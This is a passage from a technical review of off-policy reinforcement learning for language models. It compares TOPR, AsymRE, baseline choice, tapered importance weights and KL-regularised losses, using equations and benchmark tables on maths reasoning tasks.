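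TOPR and TIS performed almost identically when the effective share was high, but TOPR performed much better when it was low. In that case, the many penalties lower the probability of most completions in the data, including correct ones that resemble incorrect ones. The model can easily recover these correct completions under TOPR, but not under TIS, which gives a correct completion less weight as its probability falls.

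Yet TIS had the highest pass@1 in the comparison, by a slight margin. Le Roux and colleagues suggest that TIS may give up robustness for peak performance. But each method's peak is the best of many runs, which favours whichever method varies more. Still, the result gives no reason to expect TOPR to beat TIS when the mix of data is carefully tuned, and TOPR's advantage is that a poor mix harms it less.

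Experiments with token ratios in *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* support the asymmetry. Training became considerably more stable when every token in a rewarded completion had the same weight, and the paper concludes that ratios suit penalised completions reasonably well but not rewarded ones. Its method, ASPO, goes further than TOPR by inverting the ratio for rewarded tokens. If a rewarded token's probability has halved, ASPO gives it a weight of 2, while truncation would give it 0.5 and a constant weight would give it 1. The inverted ratio can become very large, so ASPO needs an additional limit for rewarded tokens.

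### A stress test of truncation

TOPR also caps the importance ratio for wrong completions at 1. To test whether the limits on the ratio were necessary, Le Roux and colleagues compared TOPR with full importance sampling. Both reached the same accuracy in the standard GSM8K experiment, but with full importance sampling the average size of the gradient kept growing as the model moved away from the data.

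Two features of the experiment protected the model from these large gradients. Gradient clipping limited the size of every update to 1, so a completion with a ratio of 52 could not make an update 52 times as large. Also, only about a third of the completions were wrong. The researchers therefore repeated the test with 60% wrong completions and a gradient limit of 100.

TOPR did less well than before but still improved on the starting model. Full importance sampling made the model worse. By the end of training, 31% of its outputs were "bad reasonings" (apparently solutions with no readable answer), compared with 12% for the starting model.

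The test increased penalties and loosened gradient clipping at the same time, so it does not separate their effects. It does show that truncation acts as a second safeguard, which matters when gradient clipping is missing or badly set. With ordinary clipping and mostly right completions, leaving truncation out would do little harm. The ratio on wrong completions still matters in that case, since plain REINFORCE collapsed even with standard clipping.

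### Training a verifier

Le Roux and colleagues also used TOPR to train an 8-billion-parameter *generative verifier*, a model that reads a solution, writes out its reasoning and then states whether the solution is right. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model write 16 solutions to each of the 7,500 MATH training problems, then collected four verifications of each solution, which made 480,000 training examples.

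For each test problem, the verifier judged 32 sampled solutions four times each. These judgements gave every solution a score, and the answer with the highest total score was chosen. Without a verifier, the most frequent answer was chosen.

| Verifier | Accuracy of its verdicts | Unreadable verdicts | Problems solved with 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 55.5% |
| Llama 3 8B before training | 32.6% | 34.2% | 56.7% |
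| Llama 3 8B trained with TOPR | 70.9% | 0.9% | 61.5% |

The verifier's accuracy before training was 32.6%, below chance for a yes-or-no question, but a third of its verdicts were unreadable. If these count as errors, about 50% of the readable verdicts were right before training and about 72% afterwards. TOPR therefore improved both the format of the verdicts and the judgement. The near-chance accuracy of the readable verdicts before training explains why the verifier added only 1.2 points to the majority vote then, compared with 6.0 after training.

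These figures compare a trained verifier with an untrained one. They show that TOPR works on a task other than solving problems, but another method might have improved the verifier as much.

### Long completions and other sources of data

All these experiments limited completions to 512 tokens, and μ was always the model at the start of the round. Both conditions keep the ratio of a wrong completion in a range where the taper is gradual.

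When a wrong completion is long, a tiny average change in its token probabilities can decide whether TOPR applies the full penalty or almost none. Suppose training makes each token 0.1% less likely. At 512 tokens the ratio is 0.999⁵¹², or about 0.60, so the completion keeps more than half its weight. At 10,000 tokens the ratio is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00005, and almost no penalty remains. If each of the 10,000 tokens instead becomes 0.1% more likely, the ratio is about 22,000, which TOPR caps at 1, so the full penalty applies.

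Once most wrong completions have weights near zero, TOPR is close to positive-only fine-tuning. This may discard useful information, because the ratio depends on how likely the model is to write one exact text. If its phrasing changes slightly, a model may almost never write the same 10,000 tokens but still make the same mistake just as often in slightly different words.

On almost fresh data, the changes that Li and colleagues logged for texts nearly this long would give a wrong completion a TOPR weight of roughly 0.3 to 0.5, so the weight still falls gradually. The switch becomes a problem for long completions when the data are much older.

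Taking the nth root of the ratio, as GSPO does, would overcorrect, since the 10,000-token completion would keep a weight of 0.999. Huo and colleagues describe a family of tapers that allows something in between:

$$w(\rho) = \min(\rho^{\beta},\, 1)$$

Standard TOPR is the case β = 1. With β = 0.1, the 10,000-token completion has a weight of about 0.37. The weight also shrinks more slowly, so the probability of a repeatedly penalised option falls roughly as 1/t¹⁰ instead of 1/t, which is much faster but still slower than exponential. The right β presumably depends on completion length.

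Data from another source raise a similar difficulty. When μ is the starting model, every ratio begins at 1 and the taper takes effect gradually. If another model wrote the completions, the ratios may be extreme from the first update. For example, a 500-token wrong completion whose tokens are on average 10% less likely under π starts with a ratio of about 10⁻²³, so TOPR would learn effectively nothing from it. Le Roux and colleagues note that using a different μ appears to pose numerical challenges and leave it to future work.

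The trainer may not have the right μ. *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* (2026) points out that when generation and training run separately, the version of the model needed for a clean correction can be missing. The meaning of the ratio is then unclear even before it is limited. TOPR avoids this problem for correct completions because it gives them a weight of 1, which doesn't require knowing μ. It can therefore learn from correct solutions written by people, for instance.

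### TOPR as a baseline in later studies

Later researchers have mostly tested TOPR in continuous training, where the generator receives new parameters at intervals. The results range from no difference to complete collapse.

In *Part II*, a report on Alibaba's training system ROLL Flash, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared TOPR with GRPO, truncation, CISPO and a version of PPO for old data. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on maths problems and limited the age of the data to two updates in one experiment and eight in another. All the methods, including plain GRPO, reached about the same pass@1 as training on fresh data. With data this recent, ratios have little time to move away from 1, so TOPR's special treatment of right completions makes little difference. Lu, Liu and colleagues also introduced a weighted version of TOPR with an adjustable balance between right and wrong completions, and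 reported that it improved stability.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) ran a much harder test in *GEPO*. They simulated training across distant computers with slow connections, so data could be up to 64 updates old. Their method, also called GEPO, divides π(y) by an average of μ's probabilities over the group of completions for a problem, so one very small μ(y) can't produce a huge weight. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with a limit of 2,000 tokens per completion and measured pass@1 on four sets of maths problems. The table gives the average at the best checkpoint and at the end of training. The starting model scored 21.5%.

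| Method | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation with a KL penalty | 38.1% | 0.0% |
| TOPR | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| TOPR with a KL penalty | 40.8% | 23.3% |
| CISPO with a KL penalty | 34.5% | 16.9% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 38.9% | 37.7% |
| GEPO with a KL penalty | 43.5% | 43.5% |

TOPR's best checkpoint beat those of truncation, CISPO and GRPO, but by the end of training, the TOPR model solved nothing. Adding a KL penalty, which TOPR is meant to make unnecessary, prevented only part of this decline. GRPO's performance hardly declined from its lower peak.

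This does not contradict the proof that TOPR's objective has a ceiling, because the proof applies to a fixed μ. In continuous training, every refresh changes μ and so creates a new objective. Each objective has a ceiling, but training on a long series of them can still harm the model. The drift that Marek and Ryabinin describe could have contributed, because TOPR does not correct the pull of rewarded completions towards the generator. But truncation partly corrects this pull, and training with truncation also collapsed, even with a KL penalty. Longer completions may also have weakened the penalties through the switch effect. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues conclude that limiting the weights is not enough for stability at high latency, but their experiment does not identify the cause of the collapse.

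On a fixed data set, the setting TOPR was designed for, Huo and colleagues obtained results closer to the original ones. They first tested the idea behind tapering on a small artificial problem with continuous actions. Removing the penalties on actions already unlikely under the current policy prevented collapse, while removing those on likely actions did not. This agrees with TOPR's premise that old, improbable failures cause collapse. However, the policy in that problem was a bell curve, for which the push from a failure grows with its distance from the centre, whereas in a softmax the push stays bounded.

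Their method, DRPO, leaves a penalty at full strength until the completion's probability under π falls below a threshold, then shrinks it exponentially as the log-probability falls further. The rule depends only on π, so it needs no record of μ. They compared it with a variant of TOPR on Countdown, the number puzzle, using a model with 0.5 billion parameters:

| Measure | TOPR variant | DRPO |
|---|---|---|
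| Solved when always choosing the likeliest token | 7.53% | 7.62% |
| Solved at least once in eight attempts | 14.41% | 15.72% |
| Valid arithmetic expressions | 99.14% | 99.40% |

The two scored nearly the same except on the second measure, and both remained stable while reusing the same stored failures. A program, not a language model, generated the data, so there was no original μ. The TOPR variant used a fitted reference model instead, and Huo and colleagues state that this variant does not reproduce the standard algorithm. The comparison therefore tests the shape of the taper more than TOPR itself.

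TOPR is also available in general training software. ModelScope's *trinity.algorithm.policy_loss_fn.topr_policy_loss module*, a documentation page for the Trinity-RFT library, describes a TOPR loss with a threshold, zero by default, on the reward minus the baseline. The baseline therefore affects which completions receive full weight and which receive the taper.

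## The baseline and the balance between positives and negatives

The baseline affects only the noise in the updates when the data is fresh, but on old data it also changes what the model learns. Published advice on setting it looks contradictory. Arnal and colleagues recommend a baseline slightly below the average reward, which puts most of the training weight on correct completions. Le Roux and colleagues got their best results with one well above the average, which puts 80 to 90% of the weight on wrong completions.

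### A pull towards the old policy or a push away from it

With a baseline b and a fixed data set, REINFORCE climbs

$$J_{\mu,b}(\pi) = \sum_y \mu(y)\,\big(R(y)-b\big)\log \pi(y)$$

Le Roux and colleagues show that this objective is a sum of KL divergences. For rewards of +1 and −1,

$$J_{\mu,b}(\pi) = -\,p\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu^+\|\,\pi) + (1-p)\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu^-\|\,\pi) + b\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi) + \text{constant}$$

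where p is the share of right completions in the data, and μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the distributions of the right and the wrong ones. Training moves π towards μ⁺ and away from μ⁻ whatever the baseline. A negative baseline also pulls π towards μ as a whole, including its wrong completions. A positive baseline pushes π away from μ as a whole, including its right completions.

The baseline is harmless on fresh data because KL(μ‖π) has its minimum at π = μ, where its gradient is zero. The pull or push appears only once π has moved away from μ.

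Yao and colleagues interpret a lowered baseline in the same way. Lowering it by β adds β times the average log-probability of the stored completions to the objective, so the model partly imitates its older version.

### The limit policy of AsymRE

Asymmetric REINFORCE (AsymRE), which Arnal and colleagues released in June 2025, is REINFORCE on old data with no importance ratio and a baseline below the average reward. Their main theorem describes where such training ends if every completion has its own logit. The average push on the logit of completion y is

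$$a(y) - (\bar R - b)\,\pi(y), \qquad a(y) = \mu(y)\,\big(R(y)-b\big)$$

where R̄ is the average reward under μ. The data fix a(y), but the other part changes as the model trains:

- If b is below R̄, a completion's push weakens as its probability grows. This brake lets several completions keep some probability.
- If b equals R̄, the brake disappears and every push stays constant. The completion with the largest a(y) ends up with all the probability, unless several tie.
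- If b is above R̄, probable completions get an extra push upwards. The outcome then depends on where training starts.

With b below R̄, the limit policy is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\max\big(a(y)-\tau,\; 0\big)}{\bar R - b}$$

where τ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Completions with a(y) below τ disappear.

Yao and colleagues give a small example of what can go wrong. A model has three options with rewards 0, 0.8 and 1. The old policy chose them with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, for an average reward of 0.58.

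If training starts from the old policy, the average pushes on the first update are −0.174, 0.132 and 0.042, whatever the baseline. The middle option gets the largest push because the old policy chose it six times as often as the best one. On fresh data, training would start to penalise the middle option once the model chose it 90% of the time and the best one 10%, because the average reward would then be 0.82. On old data with a baseline of 0.58, the pushes never change, so the model ends up always choosing the middle option.

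A lower baseline can prevent this. At b = 0.3, the values of a(y) are −0.09, 0.30 and 0.07, and R̄ − b is 0.28. The two positive values add up to 0.37, which is 0.09 more than 0.28. Subtracting half of this excess, 0.045, from each and dividing the results by 0.28 gives probabilities of 0.91 and 0.09.

The table gives the limit policy for several baselines. The last column shows the result of 20 rounds, where the trainer copies the limit policy into μ after each round and trains again with the same baseline.

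| Baseline | Probabilities after one round | Average reward | Best option after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.19, 0.68, 0.13 | 0.67 | 58% |
| 0 | 0, 0.83, 0.17 | 0.83 | 94% |
| 0.3 | 0, 0.91, 0.09 | 0.82 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.80 | 0% |
| 0.58 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.80 | 0% |

With a baseline of 0.5, the best option disappears in the first round and never returns, even though 0.5 is below the average reward. Arnal and colleagues prove that, in general, repeated rounds find the best option only if the baseline is below a cut-off, which is 0.4 in this example. They also prove that no round lowers the expected reward if the baseline is below R̄.

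A very low baseline is safe but slow. With baseline b, each round after the first multiplies the odds of the best option relative to the middle one by (1 − b)/(0.8 − b). This factor is 1.11 at a baseline of −1, 1.25 at 0 and 1.4 at 0.3.

When the baseline is above the average reward, the model can end up choosing even the worst option. With a baseline of 0.9, a model that starts out almost certain of the option with zero reward becomes completely certain of it. The data penalise that option with a weight of −0.27, but this is outweighed by the extra push of 0.32 that the option gets for being probable.

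### Settled probabilities and drifting logits

The theorem and the warning by Le Roux and colleagues that the objective is unbounded unless the baseline is at or below the lowest reward are both correct, though they seem to conflict. At b = 0.3 in the example, the probabilities settle while the logits keep changing. With each update, the worst option's logit falls by 0.09 times the learning rate, and the other two each rise by 0.045 times the learning rate.

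This endless drift does no harm when every option has its own logit. In a language model, completions share parameters, so pushing one completion's logit down also affects all the others, and the drift could cause damage. The theorem is therefore a guide to where to put the baseline, but it doesn't guarantee that a language model will stay stable there.

### AsymRE on bandits and language models

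Arnal and colleagues first checked the theorem on a problem with 100 options, whose rewards they drew at random between 0 and 1. The old policy's average reward was about 0.5405. Many options remained after a round of training when the baseline was just below this average, but only one did when the baseline was at or above it. No baseline gave an average reward above about 0.89 after one round, although the best option had a reward of 0.999.

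They then ran 40 rounds of 500 updates each. Runs with baselines at or above the average stopped improving after the first round. Runs with baselines slightly below it, at 0.525 and 0.54, kept improving but ended lower than runs with baselines of 0.5 or less.

The language-model experiments measured the baseline relative to the mean reward of the eight completions for each prompt. Prompts differ in difficulty, so one fixed baseline would be above the average reward for some prompts and below it for others. The experiments trained Llama 8B, Llama 3B and Qwen 3B on MATH, with rewards of +1 and −1. The generator received new parameters every 250 updates, so the data were up to 249 updates old. Each update used 128 completions, or 32,000 between refreshes.

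Training accuracy tended to rise as the baseline approached the group mean from below, and test accuracy did the same more weakly. Accuracy collapsed once the baseline reached the mean, and it collapsed sooner the further above the mean the baseline was. On Llama 8B, all seven runs with the baseline at the group mean collapsed, while the seven runs with it 0.1 lower were stable. Tests on 142,000 harder problems from the NuminaMath collection supported the same conclusion.

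The collapse is worse than the theorem predicts. In the three-option example, settling on one option still gives a reward of 0.80. Arnal and colleagues suggest that collapse harms a language model more because it needs varied answers to handle many different problems. The model's entropy fell faster with higher baselines, which fits this explanation.

However, with the baseline exactly at the mean, training collapsed only at the very end. It would take longer runs to tell whether lowering the baseline by 0.1 prevents a collapse or only postpones it.

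AsymRE with this setting also learned faster than GRPO and finished with higher test accuracy on both Llama 8B and Qwen 3B. Arnal and colleagues call this comparison preliminary, and they did not test AsymRE with an importance ratio or a KL penalty.

### A comparison with GRPO on longer completions

Lei and colleagues found a much smaller advantage when they compared the two methods with MinPRO on Qwen3-8B-Base. The table gives pass@1 on each of their seven tests.

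| Test | GRPO, 32–47 updates old | AsymRE, 32–47 updates old | GRPO, 64–79 updates old | AsymRE, 64–79 updates old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 63.3 | 58.8 | 60.5 | 59.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 23.1 | 22.0 | 19.1 | 17.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.5 | 14.2 | 15.2 | 13.3 |
| MATH-500 | 70.2 | 79.2 | 74.4 | 74.6 |
| Olympiad | 40.4 | 43.8 | 43.6 | 42.6 |
| Minerva | 29.0 | 34.9 | 34.2 | 35.3 |
| GSM8K | 80.4 | 85.8 | 82.2 | 87.8 |
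| Average | 46.4 | 48.4 | 47.0 | 47.2 |

MinPRO averaged 59.4 and 58.3 on the same data, so moving the baseline made little difference compared with a better ratio.

Lei and colleagues used a modified version of AsymRE. They moved the baseline halfway from the group mean to the lowest reward in the group, then divided the advantages by the standard deviation, as GRPO does. When half of a group is correct, this gives correct completions 75% of the total weight, compared with 55% under the original method with its offset of 0.1.

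Lowering the baseline also shifts weight towards easy problems. GRPO gives the same total weight to a problem that the model solves 10% of the time as to one it solves 90% of the time. With the baseline halfway between the mean reward and the lowest reward, the easier problem gets almost four times as much. This may be why AsymRE gained on GSM8K and lost on all three AMC and AIME competition sets at both levels of staleness.

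Other differences make this a harder test. Completions could be ten times as long as in the experiments of Arnal and colleagues, and the learning rate was about 17 times as high. Each score comes from a method's best checkpoint, which hides any benefit from avoiding a late collapse.

### The effective share of positives

Le Roux and colleagues describe the baseline as a way to change the mix of the data without adding or removing any. With rewards of +1 and −1, a baseline b gives each right completion a weight of 1 − b and each wrong one a weight of 1 + b. If a fraction p of the data is right, the effective share of positives is

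$$\tilde p = \frac{p\,(1-b)}{p\,(1-b) + (1-p)(1+b)}$$

Suppose half the completions are right and b = 0.8. Right completions then have a weight of 0.2 and wrong ones 1.8, so the effective share of right completions is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9), or 10%. With b = −1, wrong completions have zero weight and the share is 100%.

A baseline b equal to the average reward, 2p − 1, always gives right completions half the total weight, because the weight on right completions, p(1 − b), and the weight on wrong ones, (1 − p)(1 + b), both equal 2p(1 − p). A lower baseline gives right completions more than half, and a higher one gives them less.

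Le Roux and colleagues looked for the best effective share of positive examples for TOPR by varying the baseline on two sets of 50,000 GSM8K completions, one with 10% correct and the other with 50%. On both sets, test accuracy peaked at an effective share of about 10 to 20% and fell markedly above 50%. On MATH, with 10% of the data correct, the best share was again 10 to 20%.

The next table lists the baselines that produce this share. The last row roughly matches the full GSM8K data set, in which about two thirds of the completions were correct.

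| Right completions in the data | Average reward | Baseline for a 20% share | Baseline for a 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.80 | −0.38 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 67% | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.89 |

The best baseline is far above the average reward in every row. The main TOPR experiments used no baseline, so their effective share of positive examples on GSM8K was about 67%, well outside the best range.

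Choosing completions to get the right mix of correct and incorrect ones worked slightly but consistently better than using a baseline to reach the same share. One possible reason is variety, since a set of 50,000 completions with 10% correct contains 45,000 different failures, while a set with 50% correct contains only 25,000.

Le Roux and colleagues used this finding in a method they call Anna Karenina sampling, after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike. They sample 64 solutions to each problem, keep only the first correct one, and fill the rest of the batch with incorrect ones chosen at random. GSM8K has 7,473 training problems, so at most 15% of a batch of 50,000 solutions can be correct. After several rounds of training, the method reached a pass@1 of 79.6% on GSM8K, compared with 75.4% for a uniform sample. It helped less in the early rounds on MATH, when correct solutions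 were scarce.

### Why the two recommendations differ

AsymRE works best when positives have a share just above 50%, and TOPR when they have a share of 10 to 20%. The most obvious explanation is that TOPR's taper weakens penalties as they take effect. This removes the danger of old failures, so TOPR can start with many strong penalties. AsymRE has no taper, so its baseline has to limit the penalties.

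With an effective share of 10%, right completions start with 10% of the weight. They have half the weight once the average ratio of the wrong completions falls to 0.11, and 86% once it falls to 0.018. A TOPR run that starts with mostly penalties can therefore end up close to imitation of the right completions.

The GSM8K experiment of Le Roux and colleagues supports part of this explanation. Plain REINFORCE collapsed, while TOPR kept improving. Neither used a baseline, and they differ only in TOPR's taper on wrong completions, so the taper kept the penalties from causing collapse at that share of them.

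REINFORCE's collapse here is consistent with AsymRE's advice to keep the baseline below the average reward. Its baseline of 0 was below the overall average of about 0.33, but the average differs from problem to problem. For any problem that the model solved less than half the time, the average reward was negative, so a baseline of 0 was too high.

No experiment shows that the taper causes the drop in the best share from above 50% to 10 to 20%. To show that, researchers would have to vary the share on the same data with and without the taper. Le Roux and colleagues varied the share for TOPR and truncated importance sampling, which both taper the penalties, while Arnal and colleagues varied it only without a taper. The two studies also differ in how often they refreshed the data and in whether the baseline followed each problem's average.

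That last difference suggests another explanation. With a fixed baseline b, the total weight on a problem that the model solves a fraction s of the time is proportional to 1 + b(1 − 2s). At b = 0.8, a problem solved 10% of the time has 4.6 times as much weight as one solved 90% of the time. At b = −1, the easier problem has nine times as much weight as the harder one. TOPR may therefore do well with a high baseline partly because hard problems then get more of the total weight.

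Le Roux and colleagues suggest that the share of positives may affect accuracy by changing how much weight hard problems get. When they sorted the training problems by difficulty, the shares with the highest accuracy also seemed to be those that gave hard problems more weight. They cite earlier theory that a model generalises better when its loss is similar across training examples, which is a reason to concentrate on problems where the loss is high. They also offer an explanation based on KL divergence, in which a larger share of positives keeps π closer to μ and so limits how far π can improve before it needs new data.

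### Separating the balance from difficulty

Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, point out that a moved baseline changes the balance by different amounts on different problems. AsymRE with an offset of 0.1 and groups of eight shows how uneven this is:

| Right completions in the group | Weight of each right one | Weight of each wrong one | Effective share of positives |
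|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | +0.10 | – |
| 1 | +1.85 | −0.15 | 64% |
| 4 | +1.10 | −0.90 | 55% |
| 7 | +0.35 | −1.65 | 60% |
| 8 | +0.10 | – | 100% |

In the top row, AsymRE makes all eight wrong completions more likely, because the only remaining part of its update imitates the old policy.

Decugis and colleagues changed the balance alone by keeping the group mean as the baseline and dividing the weights of wrong completions by a constant δ. The effective share of positives is then δ/(1 + δ) for every problem with both correct and wrong completions. They tested this method, AsymGRPO, with PPO clipping on programming and maths problems.

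Favouring successes made the model's entropy collapse, and favouring failures raised it. The best balance depended on the model. The researchers chose a δ of 0.3 or 0.5 for a 7-billion-parameter model, giving successes a share of 23% or 33%, and 0.8 for a 32-billion-parameter model, a share of 44%. They suggest that a small model's correct solutions follow a few brittle patterns, so rewarding them narrows the model too much.

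They recommend starting with equal weight on positives and negatives, and favouring negatives only if entropy falls too low. Their full method, FADE, does this automatically and keeps the share of positives between 23% and 50%.

These shares are between those of TOPR and AsymRE. PPO clipping also limits the penalties on old failures, so the results are consistent with the idea that a model tolerates more penalties when something limits those on old failures. But the experiments varied the balance and the difficulty, not the age of the data or the rule that limits penalties, so they do not settle the question.

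The effect on entropy also conflicts with the AsymRE experiments, in which a higher baseline, which puts more weight on failures, made entropy fall faster. Either result is plausible in theory. Penalties push likely tokens up more than unlikely ones (the squeezing effect), which narrows the distribution. However, Decugis and colleagues show that Adam, the standard optimiser, rescales these pushes so that all the tokens the model never samples rise by about the same amount, which flattens the distribution.

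Arnal and colleagues also used a version of Adam, so the optimiser alone cannot explain the difference. They trained on older data without clipping, and in that setting penalties more often fall on completions that are already improbable. This would favour narrowing, but neither study tested this explanation.

### A lowered baseline as pessimism

Cao and colleagues (October 2026) give a theoretical reason to lower the baseline. Their argument comes from offline reinforcement learning, where a learner can easily overestimate choices that are rare in its data. The usual remedy is *pessimism*, or assuming the worst about whatever the data leave uncertain.

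They study a version of AsymRE with a KL penalty, in which the reward of a completion is

$$R(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where π_ref is a reference model. The baseline is the group mean of these rewards minus a small shift δ (unrelated to the δ of AsymGRPO). The update then splits into a group-relative update, like GRPO's without the ratio, and δ times a supervised update towards the stored completions.

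The supervised part makes the learner pessimistic. Cao and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the objective behind this update has the same solution as a game between the policy and an opponent:

$$\max_\pi\; \min_{\hat R}\; \Big[\, V_{\hat R}(\pi) - V_{\hat R}(\mu) + \eta \cdot \text{misfit}(\hat R) \,\Big]$$

The opponent chooses a reward function R̂ that makes π look as poor as possible compared with μ. V is the expected reward under R̂ minus the KL penalty. The misfit measures how much R̂ disagrees with the rewards in the data, so the opponent is penalised for contradicting those rewards but not for assigning low rewards to completions that the data do not contain. A policy can therefore do well only through completions that the data support. A smaller η corresponds to a larger shift δ and a more pessimistic learner.

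Lowering the baseline weakens the requirement on the data. With the baseline at the group mean, the guarantee needs *all-policy coverage*, meaning the data must cover the behaviour of every policy the model could represent. Lowering it reduces this requirement to *single-policy coverage*. The learned policy is then nearly as good as any policy that the data cover well, even if they cover others badly.

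The earlier example shows how different these conditions are. For a choice among separate options, the measure of coverage is

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \mu) = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\mu(y)} - 1$$

A policy that always picks the best option, which μ chose 10% of the time, has a χ² of 9. No other policy over the three options has a higher value, so the data cover them all reasonably well. If there were a fourth option that μ chose once in a million attempts, a policy that always picked it would have a χ² of about a million. The error bound for the unshifted baseline grows with the square root of 1 plus the worst χ², so this factor would rise from about 3 to 1,000. The bound for the lowered baseline would still use the value of 9 when the comparison is with the policy that always picks the best option.

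In both cases the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of prompts. The shift in the theorem also shrinks at this rate. With m completions per prompt it is

$$\delta = \frac{m-1}{2m\sqrt{n}}$$

For eight completions to each of 7,500 prompts, this gives a shift of 0.005. The offset of 0.1 in the AsymRE experiments is equivalent to 0.05 when rewards run from 0 to 1, ten times the shift above. The theorem is a better guide to how the shift should change with the amount of data than to its exact size, but it implies that a larger data set needs less pessimism.

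The result does not directly cover the original AsymRE, which has no KL penalty. Cao and colleagues say the penalty is essential to their analysis, and the three-option example shows why. A baseline at the average reward leads to the middle option without the penalty, however much data there is. The penalty lowers a completion's adjusted reward as π makes that completion more likely, so the push on the middle option is no longer constant.

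The proof also assumes that the policy class contains the best policy, that training finds the exact minimum of its objective, and that mixing the log-probabilities of any two policies in the class gives a policy that is also in the class. A language model with a fixed number of parameters may not satisfy these conditions.

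## Learning from old data without importance weights

The guarantee that Cao and colleagues prove for a lowered baseline requires a KL penalty but no importance ratio. Several research groups argue more generally that training on old data does not need the ratio. With a KL penalty, the best policy satisfies an equation for each completion separately. Training can enforce this equation on completions from any source, so old data need not be reweighted to resemble fresh data. Ordinary group-relative REINFORCE already takes steps towards satisfying the equation. On this view, stability comes from limiting how far the model moves, which a KL term or clipping can do without importance weights.

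### The condition at the KL-regularised optimum

Suppose training maximises the expected reward minus β KL(π‖π_ref), where π_ref is a reference policy, such as the starting model or μ itself. If the model could set every completion's probability freely, the best policy would be

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

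$$R(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \beta \log Z$$

The right-hand side does not depend on y, so at the optimum the *adjusted reward* on the left is the same for every completion, correct or incorrect.

The table shows this for the earlier example with three options, using the old policy as the reference and β = 0.5.

| Option | Reward | Reference | Optimum | β × log-ratio | Adjusted reward |
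|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 | 30% | 7.5% | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| Middle | 0.8 | 60% | 74.1% | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Best | 1 | 10% | 18.4% | 0.31 | 0.69 |

The middle option is still the most likely because the penalty keeps the policy near its reference. Each time the trainer makes the optimum the new reference and solves again, the odds of the best option relative to the middle one rise by a factor of about 1.5. After 20 rounds, the best option's probability is above 99%.

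### A loss for data from any source

The policy gradient is an average over the model's own completions, which is why old data need a correction. The condition above contains no average. For a group of completions of one prompt, training can simply reduce the differences between their adjusted rewards:

$$L(\pi) = \sum_{i<j} (a_i - a_j)^2, \qquad a_i = R(y_i) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i)}$$

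This loss is zero at π\*, regardless of where the completions came from. Taking differences also removes β log Z, which is infeasible to compute because Z is a sum over all possible texts.

The source of the data still matters in one respect, because it determines which completions the data cover. If the data contain only the worst and middle options, the loss sets their relative odds at about 1 to 10 but does not determine the probability of the best option. Yao and colleagues note that the loss identifies the optimum only with unlimited samples that cover the possible completions well enough. Importance weighting has a similar requirement, so dropping the importance ratio does not remove the need for coverage.

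An importance weight would only shrink the penalty on an old failure towards zero, but the loss can reverse it. For example, the wrong completion that μ generated 30% of the time has fallen to a probability of 0.001 under π. With μ as the reference, its log-ratio is −5.7, so at β = 0.5 its adjusted reward is −1 + 2.85 = 1.85. This is higher than the adjusted reward of a right completion whose probability has not changed, so training starts to raise the wrong completion's probability again.

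Log-ratios are also much less noisy than ratios on long texts because they add up across tokens instead of multiplying. In the earlier 500-token example, the ratio has a variance of 144, while the log-ratio has a standard deviation of about 2.2. At 10,000 tokens, the ratio's variance is about 10⁴³, while the log-ratio's standard deviation is about 10.

### Group-relative REINFORCE as a single step

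Yao and colleagues derive group-relative REINFORCE from this loss by using the current model as the reference at each update. Every log-ratio is then zero when the trainer computes the gradient, and each pair of completions contributes

$$\nabla (a_i - a_j)^2 = -2\beta\,(R_i - R_j)\,\big(\nabla \log \pi(y_i) - \nabla \log \pi(y_j)\big)$$

Adding up all pairs among K completions gives

$$\nabla L = -2\beta K \sum_{i=1}^{K} (R_i - \bar R)\, \nabla \log \pi(y_i)$$

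where R̄ is the group's mean reward. A step that lowers the loss is therefore a REINFORCE step with the group mean as the baseline. The derivation never assumes that the current model wrote the completions.

This does not prove that repeated steps on old data lead to a good policy. The reference changes after every update, so the log-ratios never accumulate and the penalty never restrains the model. The model can still settle on the wrong answer, as in the three-option example. Yao and colleagues do not guarantee convergence.

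They recommend limiting how far the policy moves and choosing which examples to emphasise. Giving some pairs more weight in the loss leads to a REINFORCE update with reweighted examples and a matching baseline. This justifies practices such as discarding some of the failures, even on fresh data, where discarding them would bias the ordinary policy gradient. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, giving high-reward completions more weight produced higher rewards than GRPO at a similar KL distance from the starting model.

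### DPO and Kimi's mirror descent

If the reference stays fixed for many updates, the log-ratios grow and pull the model back toward it. Several methods use this pull but compare the log-ratio with different quantities.

Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Matching*, describe DPO as treating the scaled log-ratio as an implicit reward. For a preferred completion y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, the DPO loss is

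$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in reward into the probability of preferring one completion. Z cancels again, and the data can come from any source. DPO uses only the order of the two completions. If a right completion always beats a wrong one, no gap between them is large enough to minimise the loss, and training keeps widening it ever more weakly. The squared loss would stop at a gap of (R_i − R_j)/β between the log-ratios. DPO did stay stable on old GSM8K data in the comparison by Le Roux and colleagues, although it finished far below TOPR.

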